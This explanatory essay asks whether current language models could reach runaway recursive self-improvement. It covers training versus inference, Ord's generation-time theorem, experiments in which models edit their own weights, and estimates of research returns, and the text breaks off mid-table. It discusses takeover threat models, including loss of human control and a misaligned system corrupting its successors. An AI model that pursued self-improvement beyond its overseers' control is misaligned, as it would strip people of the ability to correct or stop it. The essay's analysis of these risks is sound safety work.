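# Could Current AI Models Reach Runaway Self-Improvement? The Barriers and the Evidence

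## Training, inference and what it means for a model to improve itself

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then contribute more to building their successors. People may still do most of the work, or none of it. Researchers have discussed the idea since the 1960s, though for most of that time nobody knew how to build such systems. By late 2026 the leading AI companies were pursuing it openly, and their language models already wrote much of the code for the next models. A model learns during one period and people use it in another, and this separation partly determines whether such models could set off a runaway, in which years of progress happen in months.

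### From pretraining to everyday use

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. A large model has hundreds of billions of them.

Companies publish little about how they train their best models, so open projects give the clearest view. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents six models that the team built at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the largest with about 375 billion weights. That model's training began with pretraining, the long first stage, in which software feeds the model text from web pages, computer code and scientific papers and has it predict each next token. The software compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the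 error. The largest model went through 450,000 of these steps at about 33 million tokens a step, or some 15 trillion tokens in all. The team then continued in the same way on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, and increased the length of text the model could handle at once from 8,000 tokens to 512,000.

Engineers start these runs and look after them. The K2 Team used a monitor that checked the training error every half hour and relaunched the run from a saved copy when the error jumped. Late in the first phase of pretraining, the error kept jumping at nearly the same place, and the run resumed from one saved copy more than forty times. It got past that place only after resuming from an earlier copy. The team had deliberately left the monitor without a guard against such loops so that repeated failures would bring in an engineer, who would decide how far back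 to go.

The next stage, post-training, also changes the weights. It turns a model that only continues text into one that answers questions and carries out tasks. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the attempt gets a score, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. When a program can check the result, such as by running code against its tests, researchers call the score a verifiable reward. The K2 Team trained five versions of its largest model this way, each for a different kind of work, such as search or scientific reasoning. It merged their weights into a single model, which took a few minutes, and then trained that model on demonstrations of the behaviour it still lacked. Post-training ran for 13.3 days.

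*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, gives a good record of how long it takes to produce a whole model. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished 32-billion-weight model, on a cluster of 1,024 chips. Pretraining and its extensions took about 47 of those days and post-training about nine. Post-training included repeated runs with different settings, because the theory is too weak to predict the right ones, and the team lost at least one day to unstable runs. After the release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days and published the result as an improved model, Olmo 3.1, without any new pretraining.

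Those 56 days don't include the research behind the recipe, which the team had worked out on smaller models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes the final run as the last step in a long and expensive exploration. Experimental compute is the computing power used to try out ideas rather than to train the model a company releases. At the largest companies, the training run alone can last three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper's many signatories include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

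When training ends, the developer copies the weights to its servers and people begin to use the model. Running a finished model to produce outputs is called inference. A user, or a program acting for a user, starts it, and it lasts from seconds for a short answer to many hours for a long task. The model takes the text it is given, computes a next token, adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation. The weights do not change during this process. Models now often work inside a scaffold, which is software that gives them tools, memory and a way to work in steps. A scaffold can save a note to a file during one conversation and add it to the model's input a week later. The weights still do not change, so although this looks like learning to the user, the model keeps nothing from the conversation if the file is deleted.

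A model's weights stay the same during inference partly because changing them requires an additional calculation, which inference omits. This calculation measures the error in the model's output and works out how much each weight contributed to it. Most conversations also provide no correct answer to measure the error against.

Operators have their own reason to keep the weights fixed. A released model is tested on benchmarks, reviewed by testers who try to make it misbehave, checked for compatibility with other software and, increasingly, approved by an outside party. All of these checks apply to one exact set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which proposes a way for a released model to keep learning, treats the loss of this certification as a greater obstacle than the cost of computing.

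*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) illustrates the difference between the two kinds of memory. Its experiment trains a model on twenty facts, one after another, changing the weights each time. It then tests the model on the facts without supplying them, so a right answer has to come from the weights. For comparison, it leaves the original model's weights unchanged and puts the fact in the prompt, the text the model receives along with the question. Ordinary chatbot use resembles the comparison case.

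The outputs a model produces in use can still change its weights if engineers collect them and run more training. The K2 Team found that its small models tended to fall into repetitive loops, collected examples of the loops from the models' outputs, and added a brief stage of training to discourage them.

### Good's argument and the seed AI

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the case for explosive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design even better machines. Good argued that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make. He thought it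 more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

Good's argument needs a step that he did not spell out. As Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the design process has to repeat, so that one system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at design than its maker. An explosion also does not "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a series of economic models in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* to show that it may not happen if improvements get harder to find or a necessary input runs short. Good also starts from a machine that beats everyone at everything, so his argument does not settle what happens with systems that are far better than people at some parts of research and worse at others.

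He added that the machine would be the last invention only if it were docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge took this up in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, where he called the process a runaway and argued that such a machine would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Good's machines build other machines, but a single program might instead improve itself. The usual name for such a program, "seed AI", comes from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a mailing-list post, *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed the term as his own and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of the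 available hardware or can build new infrastructure with nanotechnology. Such a program could start far below human ability, so the idea doesn't depend on Good's demanding first premise.

The idea of a program that improves itself by rewriting its own code doesn't fit language models well. The code that runs a language model is fairly short, and most of what the model can do lies in its weights, which nobody can read and edit line by line as a programmer edits code. Yudkowsky drew a more useful distinction in the post *Re: Seed AI milestones*. In "weak" self-improvement, an outside process improves the system without becoming more powerful itself. In the strong kind, the system improves the process that improves it. Pretraining on its own is weak, because the procedure that adjusts the weights works no better at the end of a run than at the beginning. A language model comes closer to the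 strong kind when it helps design the training of the next model.

### Three meanings of one phrase

People now use "recursive self-improvement" to mean three different things. It can mean that a system edits itself, for example when a model rewrites the instructions and tools in its own scaffold, which can take minutes and doesn't change the weights. It can also mean that a model helps to train its successor by writing training code, preparing data or running experiments. This has gone on for years, as John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Finally, it can mean a research process with no people in it. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use the term this way in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and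 they write that "we are not there yet."

Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for all of these, including cases where humans do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon taper off. By that broad definition, recursive self-improvement is already happening in 2026, though by Anthropic's it is still only a possibility. Because the phrase is so ambiguous, Cunningham and colleagues avoid it and ask whether progress would keep accelerating on its own. That is the better question, because a runaway depends on the answer. Asking it precisely requires several terms.

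| Term | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Feedback | What an AI system produces goes into building a later system |
| Full automation | AI systems do all of AI research and development, without human labour |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress keeps speeding up without more human labour or more computing power |
| Runaway | Self-sustaining acceleration compresses years of AI progress into months |
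| Singular growth | In a mathematical model, growth reaches infinity at a finite date |

The term "intelligence explosion" is confusing because researchers use it differently. Chan and colleagues use it to mean a runaway, while Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean singular growth, so someone can consistently doubt one and expect the other.

Feedback loops are common and usually do not lead to runaway improvement. For example, better computer chips run better chip-design software, which helps engineers design better chips. This loop has not produced a self-sustaining acceleration. As Chan and colleagues note, the chip industry has needed substantially more research labour over time just to sustain the same rate of progress.

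Full automation does not guarantee acceleration either. If a company replaced all thousand of its researchers with AI systems that did the same work at the same speed, progress would continue at the same rate. If each new model then doubled the amount of research the company did in a month, but the next improvement took three times as much research to find, each round would last one and a half times as long as the one before it. Progress would slow down even though, as Good supposed, every model was better than its maker.

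Economists who study this usually measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training computation it takes to reach a given level of ability. One simple measure is the training computation needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 at predicting text, which Cunningham and colleagues estimate fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Whether automated research speeds up or slows down depends largely on how fast research labour grows compared with how fast new ideas become harder to find. Researchers summarise this comparison in a number called the returns to research effort, or *r*. The generation time, which is how long one round of improvement takes, also matters.

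Acceleration that sustains itself may still fall well short of a runaway. If the pace of progress rose by 5 per cent every year with no added people or chips, that pace would take about fourteen years to double. This would be remarkable, but societies would have time to notice and respond.

A runaway does not require singular growth, meaning growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. Let *A* be the capability of AI systems. If *A* grows at a rate equal to *A*², then starting from 2 it reaches infinity after half a unit of time. Ord gives a similar-looking case in which *A* grows at a rate of *A* log *A*. Starting again from 2, it passes 6 after one unit of time, 160 after two and a million after three, but it remains finite at every later date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite; some limit would stop the process first. The difference between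 the two curves might hardly matter to people living through such growth.

Runaway self-improvement matters because it could end in catastrophe. Chan and colleagues warn of three dangers. Biological threats such as newly designed viruses could arrive faster than vaccines and other defences against them. People could lose control of systems far more capable than themselves, with human extinction as the extreme outcome. Whoever controlled the leading systems could also escape the usual checks on power. Ord adds that a single system with the wrong aims could deliberately corrupt all of its successors.

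People disagree about whether language models like those of late 2026 could reach runaway self-improvement. Some argue that the split between training and use slows self-improvement, because what a model works out in use does not enter any model's weights until someone trains it again or trains another model. Others argue that models able to direct the training of their successors could get past this split, because improvements would pass from one model to the next. A third group argues that the learning method itself is the limit, so faster rounds of training would not help and progress would stall until somebody found a new approach. Anthropic considers this outcome possible but unlikely.

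## The case that separate training slows self-improvement

According to this argument, a language model can't rewrite itself and immediately run the new version, as a seed AI could. Its weights stay fixed while people use it, and it can't read or edit them as a programmer edits code. A deep improvement therefore needs a new training run, which is long and expensive. Even a model that designed AI better than any human would improve in a few slow rounds.

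A post on the forum LessWrong from the time of OpenAI's GPT-4, *FOOM seems unlikely in the current LLM training paradigm*, makes the case most plainly. "Foom" is the forum's word for an AI that improves itself to great power very quickly. Even if GPT-4 could improve its own architecture, the design that determines how its weights are arranged and combined, someone would still have to train the new design from scratch, which takes a long time and is hard to do unnoticed. The post concludes that an AI is unlikely to pass through many generations in a day. One comment on the post suggests that the limit might be weeks instead of minutes.

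This claim is about speed, and it leaves open whether self-improvement could continue for a long time, one training run after another. People who take runaway self-improvement seriously accept part of the claim. Chan and colleagues list long training runs among four frictions that could hold back a runaway, but they know of no direct evidence on how much this friction matters.

### Can a model edit its own weights?

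A company could easily give a model access to the file that holds its weights, but the numbers in that file are hard to interpret. They have no labels, a single skill depends on a great many of them, and each one contributes to many skills. A programmer can look for the line of code that causes a fault, but a model would have no obvious place to start among hundreds of billions of numbers.

This part of the argument became weaker in 2026. Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of small neural networks and asked it to read, repair or write them. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a test in which the model wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a version of the computer game Breakout, in a single reply and without running any code. The network scored 517, while a network of the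 same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of ordinary training. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes a simulated car that kept driving into a ramp and stalling. GPT-6 Astra changed 3.5 per cent of the 171,664 weights that controlled the car, which then succeeded in all 1,024 trials.

These networks are tiny. The largest K2-Horizon model has about two million times as many weights as the car's controller. Networks also quickly become harder to read as they grow. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Liu and Yang, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra without tools could reliably read networks of 353 weights but did worse at 3,457.

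With tools, it can analyse a larger network. Takehi and colleagues gave it a programming environment and a language model of about 800 million weights. It traced many of the small model's failures in mathematics to one pattern in two layers and removed that pattern by changing 0.016 per cent of the weights. The small model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. But this was a very strong model repairing a very weak one. To improve itself this way, a model has to understand a network as complicated as its own.

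*Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) had a small model propose changes to its own weights. A separate program tested each change on practice questions and kept those that seemed to help. In the best runs, accuracy rose from 11.8 to 62.2 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems and from 7.0 to 32.2 per cent on MATH500. The model showed little understanding of its edits. When the list of editable parts followed the order of the layers, 62 per cent of its valid edits went to the first layer on the list. The full explanation attached to one successful edit was "The cost of one chair is $11." In one version, random changes did as well as the model's own on the school problems, although they did worse on MATH500 with the same number of attempts.

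Ling and colleagues also ran a comparison in which the unedited model kept proposing all the changes. On average, these runs went about as well as those in which the edited model took over proposing them. The edits made the model better at mathematics but not clearly better at editing, so this was what Yudkowsky called weak self-improvement.

A larger model did better in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026). The team gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to its weights, internal activity and graded answers, but blocked every tool for training. The model's best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8 per cent. Smaller models of the same family made no edit or damaged themselves, which suggests that the ability grows with size. The 27-billion-weight model also found and partly repaired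 a fault in a copy of itself, though the fault should have been easy to spot because the team had overwritten eight rows of numbers with noise 200 times as large as the normal variation.

Fan and colleagues conclude more than their results support. They argue that training and inference are separate only because of today's tools, not because intelligence requires it. But in five of the first eight sessions that included a final check, the model withdrew its edit. Every session also started from the original weights, so no edited model wrote the next edit. The edited model did reach the length limit on fewer answers. On one problem, the original had repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached that limit. Stopping a model from repeating itself is useful, but it mostly lets the model use ability it already had.

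In *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026), each edited model did write the next edit. The experiment ran for five generations, starting from another model with 27 billion weights. In each generation the model wrote eight candidate edits, and a program adopted the best one if it raised accuracy on 500 hidden problems. The successive gains on those problems were 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 percentage points. On a separate test set, accuracy rose from 76.30 to 77.75 per cent overall, or about seven more correct answers per 500 problems. These gains don't look like the start of an acceleration, although five generations of one model are limited evidence.

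A language model can therefore now edit its own weights, but nobody has shown direct edits adding nearly as much ability as a full training run. That may change, since these experiments are only weeks old.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a stricter objection. It offers a proof that a self-contained system able to direct any change to itself must also be able to produce a complete description of itself. If an operator has to give a model its own weights, the model still depends on outside help, so it is not improving itself autonomously. This matters for a seed AI in Yudkowsky's sense, but much less for runaway self-improvement, because a company that wants faster progress can give the model its weights.

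### Why deeper gains wait for training

A model can improve its scaffold, the software around it, much faster than anyone can train a new model. In Ord's comparison of feedback loops, designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, designing better pretraining takes months, and designing a better scaffold can take seconds. The shortest loops involve only a small part of what makes a system good at AI research, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if everything else stays the same.

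*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) reaches a similar view by treating an AI system as frozen weights plus code that can change. The weights plausibly limit how far the system can improve, so unlimited improvement would require new weights or a new architecture. But better code can open up new ways of working, and a system below its limit may improve in sudden jumps, so frozen weights alone are not good evidence that it is about to level off.

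Most of the deeper improvements to a model take effect through training. Better data has no effect until a model trains on it, and a better learning procedure does nothing for a model that has already been trained. If the architecture changes, the old weights generally no longer fit. A model might produce an excellent idea in an hour, but a successor could benefit only after a training run that can last months.

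One commenter on the LessWrong post argues that this slowdown would happen only once, because a model better than people at designing AI would design successors that were easier to improve, and the rapid process would then resume. Another commenter doubts that such a design has to exist, since evolution has not greatly reduced the time and resources that one human mind needs to develop. Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) concludes that retraining would slow an acceleration but not stop it.

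Both sides accept that there is a delay. Most mathematical models of self-improvement leave it out, but including it helps show what a delay can and cannot prevent.

### Where the delay enters the mathematics

Economists often describe AI progress with this equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ

Here *A* is the capability of AI systems, d*A*/d*t* is the rate at which it rises, and *k* is a constant. If the exponent *r* is 1, capability grows exponentially. If *r* is between 0 and 1, capability grows more slowly than exponentially. If *r* is above 1, capability reaches infinity at a finite date.

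Ord shows where the exponent comes from. In a standard model of innovation, progress depends on the amount of research labour raised to a power λ, and on *A* itself raised to the power 1 − β. The number λ is at most 1, because people who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts. The number β is positive, because new ideas get harder to find. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and that *A* measures how efficiently they use computing power. Research labour then equals the available computing power multiplied by *A*. Putting this into the model gives an exponent of 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. (This exponent is a different number from the returns to research effort, which economists also write as *r*, but the two pass 1 at the same point.)

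The delay disappears when the model replaces labour with computing power multiplied by *A*. A more efficient algorithm then enlarges the research workforce as soon as it is discovered, and the larger workforce immediately starts looking for the next one. The models of Cunningham and colleagues have more variables, but in them too, better algorithms immediately raise capability, and higher capability immediately raises the rate of discovery.

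AI systems improve in steps, unlike an object cooling in a room, for which instant feedback is a good assumption. Ord compares them to the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the howl grows in steps of that length. Those steps are short enough for a smooth curve to describe them well, but the steps between AI models can last months or years.

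Ord therefore counts rounds. *A*ₙ is capability after *n* rounds, and Δ*A*ₙ is the gain from the next round. *T*ₙ is the length of round *n*, or its generation time. Epidemiologists also use this term for the time from one infection to the next.

The fixed-weights argument for doubting a runaway is that *T*ₙ is long and hard to reduce. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts it mainly because of Δ*A*ₙ. In the 2026 Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert argues that friction will reduce the gains, because extra AI agents increasingly repeat each other's work and automated research is best at improving one narrow measure at a time. Lambert expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

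If capability grows in rounds of fixed length, its growth can never be singular, however much each round adds. In the earlier example of singular growth, *A* started at 2 and grew continuously at a rate of *A*². Suppose instead that each round takes one unit of time and adds *A*² at the end. Capability then goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is extremely fast, but every value is finite, and only finitely many rounds fit before any given date.

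### Ord's theorem

If rounds can get shorter, singular growth becomes possible again. Ord's theorem gives the exact condition:

*Growth is singular if and only if the sum of all the* T*ₙ converges and the sum of all the* Δ*A*ₙ *diverges to infinity.*

An infinite sum converges if it approaches a finite total, as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on approaches 1. It diverges to infinity if it eventually passes every number. This can happen even if the terms keep shrinking. For example, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on eventually passes every number, though very slowly.

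Singular growth requires the lengths of the rounds to have a finite total and the gains to have no finite total. If the lengths had no finite total, only finitely many rounds could finish before any particular date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability would still be finite on that date. If the gains had a finite total, capability could never rise above its starting level plus that total, however many rounds took place. Together, the two conditions are also sufficient. If the lengths add up to, say, 12 months, infinitely many rounds finish within 12 months, and their gains carry capability past every finite level.

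Ord calls the requirement on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. Meeting one condition cannot make up for failing the other. In Ord's first example, round *n* takes 1/*n* units of time and multiplies *A* by 2 to the power *A*, but growth is never singular because the rounds shorten too slowly. In his second, round *n* takes slightly less time, 1/*n* to the power 1.01, and growth is singular even though each round adds only 1/*n* to *A*.

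Whether a system's growth is singular is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. If both systems start at 1, the system without singular growth reaches a 620-digit value after four rounds, or just over two units of time. By then the other system has reached about 3, and its singularity is still almost a hundred units of time away.

The theorem also shows why generation time differs from the more familiar doubling time, which depends on both how long a round takes and how much it adds. If each round adds far more than the one before, the doubling time can shrink towards zero even though every round still takes six months. A falling doubling time therefore indicates very fast growth, but it doesn't show that growth will reach infinity in a finite time.

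### What a minimum generation time prevents

To see what this means for the fixed-weights argument, suppose every round doubles the ability of AI systems and the first round takes six months.

| Length of the rounds | Result |
|---|---|
| Always six months | Ability grows fourfold a year |
| 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, halving each time | Infinitely many rounds fit into 12 months, so growth is singular |
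| Halving, but never below one month | Three rounds take 10.5 months; after that, ability grows 4,096-fold a year |

In the last case, the fourth round would have taken about three weeks, but the minimum is a month. From then on, ability doubles every month, which multiplies it by 4,096 each year. After 22.5 months, it has grown 32,768-fold, compared with eightfold if every round had taken six months.

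In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined an early version of the middle case, in which AI researchers repeatedly double the speed of the computers they run on, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first took two years, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Ord doubts that anything like this could happen, because any loop needs some minimum amount of time to produce an improvement.

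A minimum generation time rules out singular growth but not a runaway. In the example with the one-month minimum, a year of progress at the original pace eventually takes two months, so six years of progress fit into one year. This would happen even if training remained a separate stage and every model's weights stayed fixed in use.

The fixed-weights argument is strong if training imposes a minimum close to the present length of a round, and weak if rounds can become many times shorter. If rounds could not get shorter than three months, the pace in the same example would rise from two doublings a year to four and then stay there, well short of a runaway. The argument also depends on the gain per round. Long rounds can still produce a runaway if each adds much more than the last, as in the sequence from 2 to 3,263,442. If each round adds only a fixed amount, even short rounds eventually produce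 only linear growth.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different approach. Burtsev models what happens after a small extra improvement in AI's ability to do research. The improvement speeds up later research, but progress also gets harder as the easier discoveries run out. Dividing the first effect by the second gives *R*. The extra improvement leads to larger ones if *R* is above 1, and its effect fades if *R* is below 1.

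The delay before an improvement appears in a better system does not affect whether *R* is above 1, but it limits how fast the effect of an extra improvement can grow. However fast the research becomes, that effect can multiply by at most *R* during each delay, so its growth rate cannot exceed ln *R* divided by the delay, where ln is the natural logarithm. If *R* is 2 and the delay is six months, the effect can grow at most fourfold a year. Shortening the delay can raise this limit, but adding researchers or chips cannot.

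Ord adds that progress could be dangerously fast even if it stopped accelerating. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stopped growing, researchers would still make a decade's worth of progress every year.

### Phases and ceilings

Ord expects generation times to reach a minimum, so growth passes through four phases. In phase 0, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. In phase 1, AI takes over more of the work and generations get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential. In phase 2, generations cannot get any shorter, and if each one still raises capability by the same proportion, growth is exponential again, at a much higher machine pace. In phase 3, capability approaches a ceiling and growth levels off. In the example with the one-month minimum, phase 1 is the first 10.5 months and phase 2 is the 4,096-fold growth that follows.

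Phase 1 could easily look like the approach to a singularity. If capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the one after, and so on for ever, it would still be finite on every date. No measurement over a limited period can settle whether growth is singular, because that depends on all the later rounds. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improvement, also lists the time between generations among the things that sustained acceleration depends on.

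Ord describes six kinds of ceiling that could bring growth to an end:

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments to learn about the world, and some systems are too chaotic to predict.
- There is a limit to how much intelligence a given amount of resources can support, and resources are finite too. The solar system has only one star.
- Silicon chips may be far less efficient than physics allows.
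- Even the best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than some other kind of program running on the same computers.
- Training data may lack information that certain skills require, including knowledge that people never put into words.
- The process may stall earlier because of some weakness in the AI system that started it.

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could stop well below the first of these, where discussions often assume it would stop, and that different explosions could stop at different levels. In Burtsev's model, this could happen because further progress gets so hard as AI systems approach the limit of one research approach that *R* falls below 1. Even a strong acceleration can then end, unless somebody finds a new approach that moves the limit.

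## The case that models training their successors could cause a runaway

A model can help build a better successor without changing its own weights. It can think up a better training method, write the code and test it on small models. Its developer can then use the method to train the next model, and run many copies of that model to do the research for the one after it.

Daniel Eth of the AI Policy Institute and Tom Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that models training their successors could cause runaway improvement. Both later signed the paper by Chan and colleagues, which describes the process in two steps. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they add to the research workforce. The larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which add to it further.

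The argument is mainly about software, which here includes algorithms, training data and how a company organises its research. Better chips take years to design and manufacture, but a developer can use an improved AI system for research almost as soon as it exists. The question is therefore whether progress could keep speeding up on a fixed stock of chips.

Chip-design software has been part of a similar loop for decades without causing a runaway. Chan and colleagues think AI research could turn out differently because AI systems would take over a growing share of the work, so each improvement would speed up more of the process. They also suggest that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's human researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. This makes it plausible that a larger workforce would speed progress up, but it is weak evidence about how much, because losing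 most of a workforce can cripple output even when a tenfold increase in workers wouldn't raise it tenfold.

### A workforce of millions

To estimate how large an automated workforce could be, Chan and colleagues divide the number of tokens a company could generate in a day by the number that one AI researcher would need for a day's work. OpenAI has enough computing power for inference to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, or ten trillion. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens, or half a million, in runs of up to eight hours. This gives:

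10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

OpenAI alone could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow that the half-million figure could be ten times too low or too high, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies currently employ thousands of researchers.

The calculation assumes AI systems that don't exist yet, ones that match top human researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems. It also uses all of OpenAI's inference capacity, leaving none for customers, although a tenth of that capacity would still support 2 million researchers on the central estimate. A more serious limitation is that the calculation only counts researchers, and 20 million of them might not all find different useful work to do.

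The AI workforce could also grow without new chips. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, the same budget would pay for 100 times as many AI researchers after eight months to two years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow by that factor. Cheaper computing accounts for part of the fall in price, so software improvements alone would take longer to produce the same growth.

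### The condition for speeding up

A growing workforce does not guarantee accelerating progress, because the research may get harder faster than the workforce grows. Chan and colleagues compare the two effects with the same standard model of innovation that Ord uses:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

The caret marks a power, *A* is here the quality of AI software, and *E* is the amount of effective research labour.

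The number λ adjusts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.7, doubling the labour raises the rate by only 62 per cent.

The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a fixed amount of labour adds the same absolute amount to *A* every year. That amount is a shrinking percentage of *A* as *A* grows, so steady exponential growth requires more and more labour.

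Once AI systems do all the research, *E* depends on *A*. In Ord's version, *A* measures how efficiently a company can run its AI systems, so research labour grows in proportion to *A*. Chan and colleagues also consider the case in which *A* measures how efficiently the company can train them. Doubling *A* then makes the AI researchers more capable instead of more numerous, and Chan and colleagues assume, with some hesitation, that this also doubles the value of their labour. In both cases, *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant, and the exponent of *A* becomes 1 + λ − β, as in Ord's derivation.

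Dividing both sides of the equation by *A* gives the growth rate, or the speed of progress in percentage terms:

(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^(λ − β)

The constant *c* is *k*^λ. The rate rises with *A* only if λ is greater than β. Economists define the returns to research effort as *r* = λ/β, so progress accelerates when *r* is above 1.

*r* is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the effort quadruples both *A* and the workforce, so each further doubling of effort takes less time than the last. If *r* is 0.5, *A* and the workforce grow by only 41 per cent, and each further doubling takes longer.

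### Two worked cases

Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.39. Because λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of *A* multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76 per cent as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how quickly better software reduces the computing power needed for training. If λ were 0.7 and β were 1, each doubling would instead take about 23 per cent longer than the one before.

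| | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 0.7, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | 1.39 | 0.7 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the one before | 76% | 123% |
| Length of the ninth doubling | About 16 days | About two years |
| Total time for nine doublings | About 17 months | About nine years |
| Growth rate afterwards | More than 10 times the initial rate | About 15% of the initial rate |

At a constant pace, nine doublings would take a little over three years. In the first case, AI progress is ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. In the second, progress slows from the start, even though AI systems do all the research and the workforce keeps growing.

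The 17-month figure depends on λ and the length of the first doubling as well as on *r*. The theory usually caps λ at 1. A λ of 1.40 would mean that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe. If λ is 1 and β is reduced to keep *r* the same, progress takes about 23 months to become ten times as fast. The length of the first doubling matters even more. If it takes nine months instead of 4.5, every later doubling also takes twice as long, and the 17 months become almost three years.

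The calculation also leaves out the delay before an improvement takes effect. The third doubling takes 2.6 months, less than a three-month training run, so only improvements that need no new pretraining could arrive that quickly.

However, both cases start at today's pace, and a workforce of millions might make research much faster as soon as it started work. Davidson and Houlden treat this initial speed-up separately from *r* in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). If research immediately became ten times as fast in the second case, nine doublings would take about 11 months. More than three years of progress at today's pace would then happen in less than one year, even as progress kept slowing down. This acceleration would not sustain itself, but society would have just as little time to respond as if it did.

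### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. In the equation, *A* can grow at a steady rate only if *E*^λ grows as fast as *A*^β. This means that λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of software quality. Rearranging gives:

*r* = growth rate of software quality ÷ growth rate of research effort

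*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies this to recent language models. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.92 in logarithmic units, and the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold, or 0.86. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives an *r* of 1.07.

Chan and colleagues rely mainly on a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used publication records to measure research effort in language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning. Their central estimates of *r* are all above 1, but two of the three 90 per cent intervals extend below it. Erdil and colleagues had earlier found a central estimate below 1 for computer chess. Tadepalli collects most of the published figures:

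| Study | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
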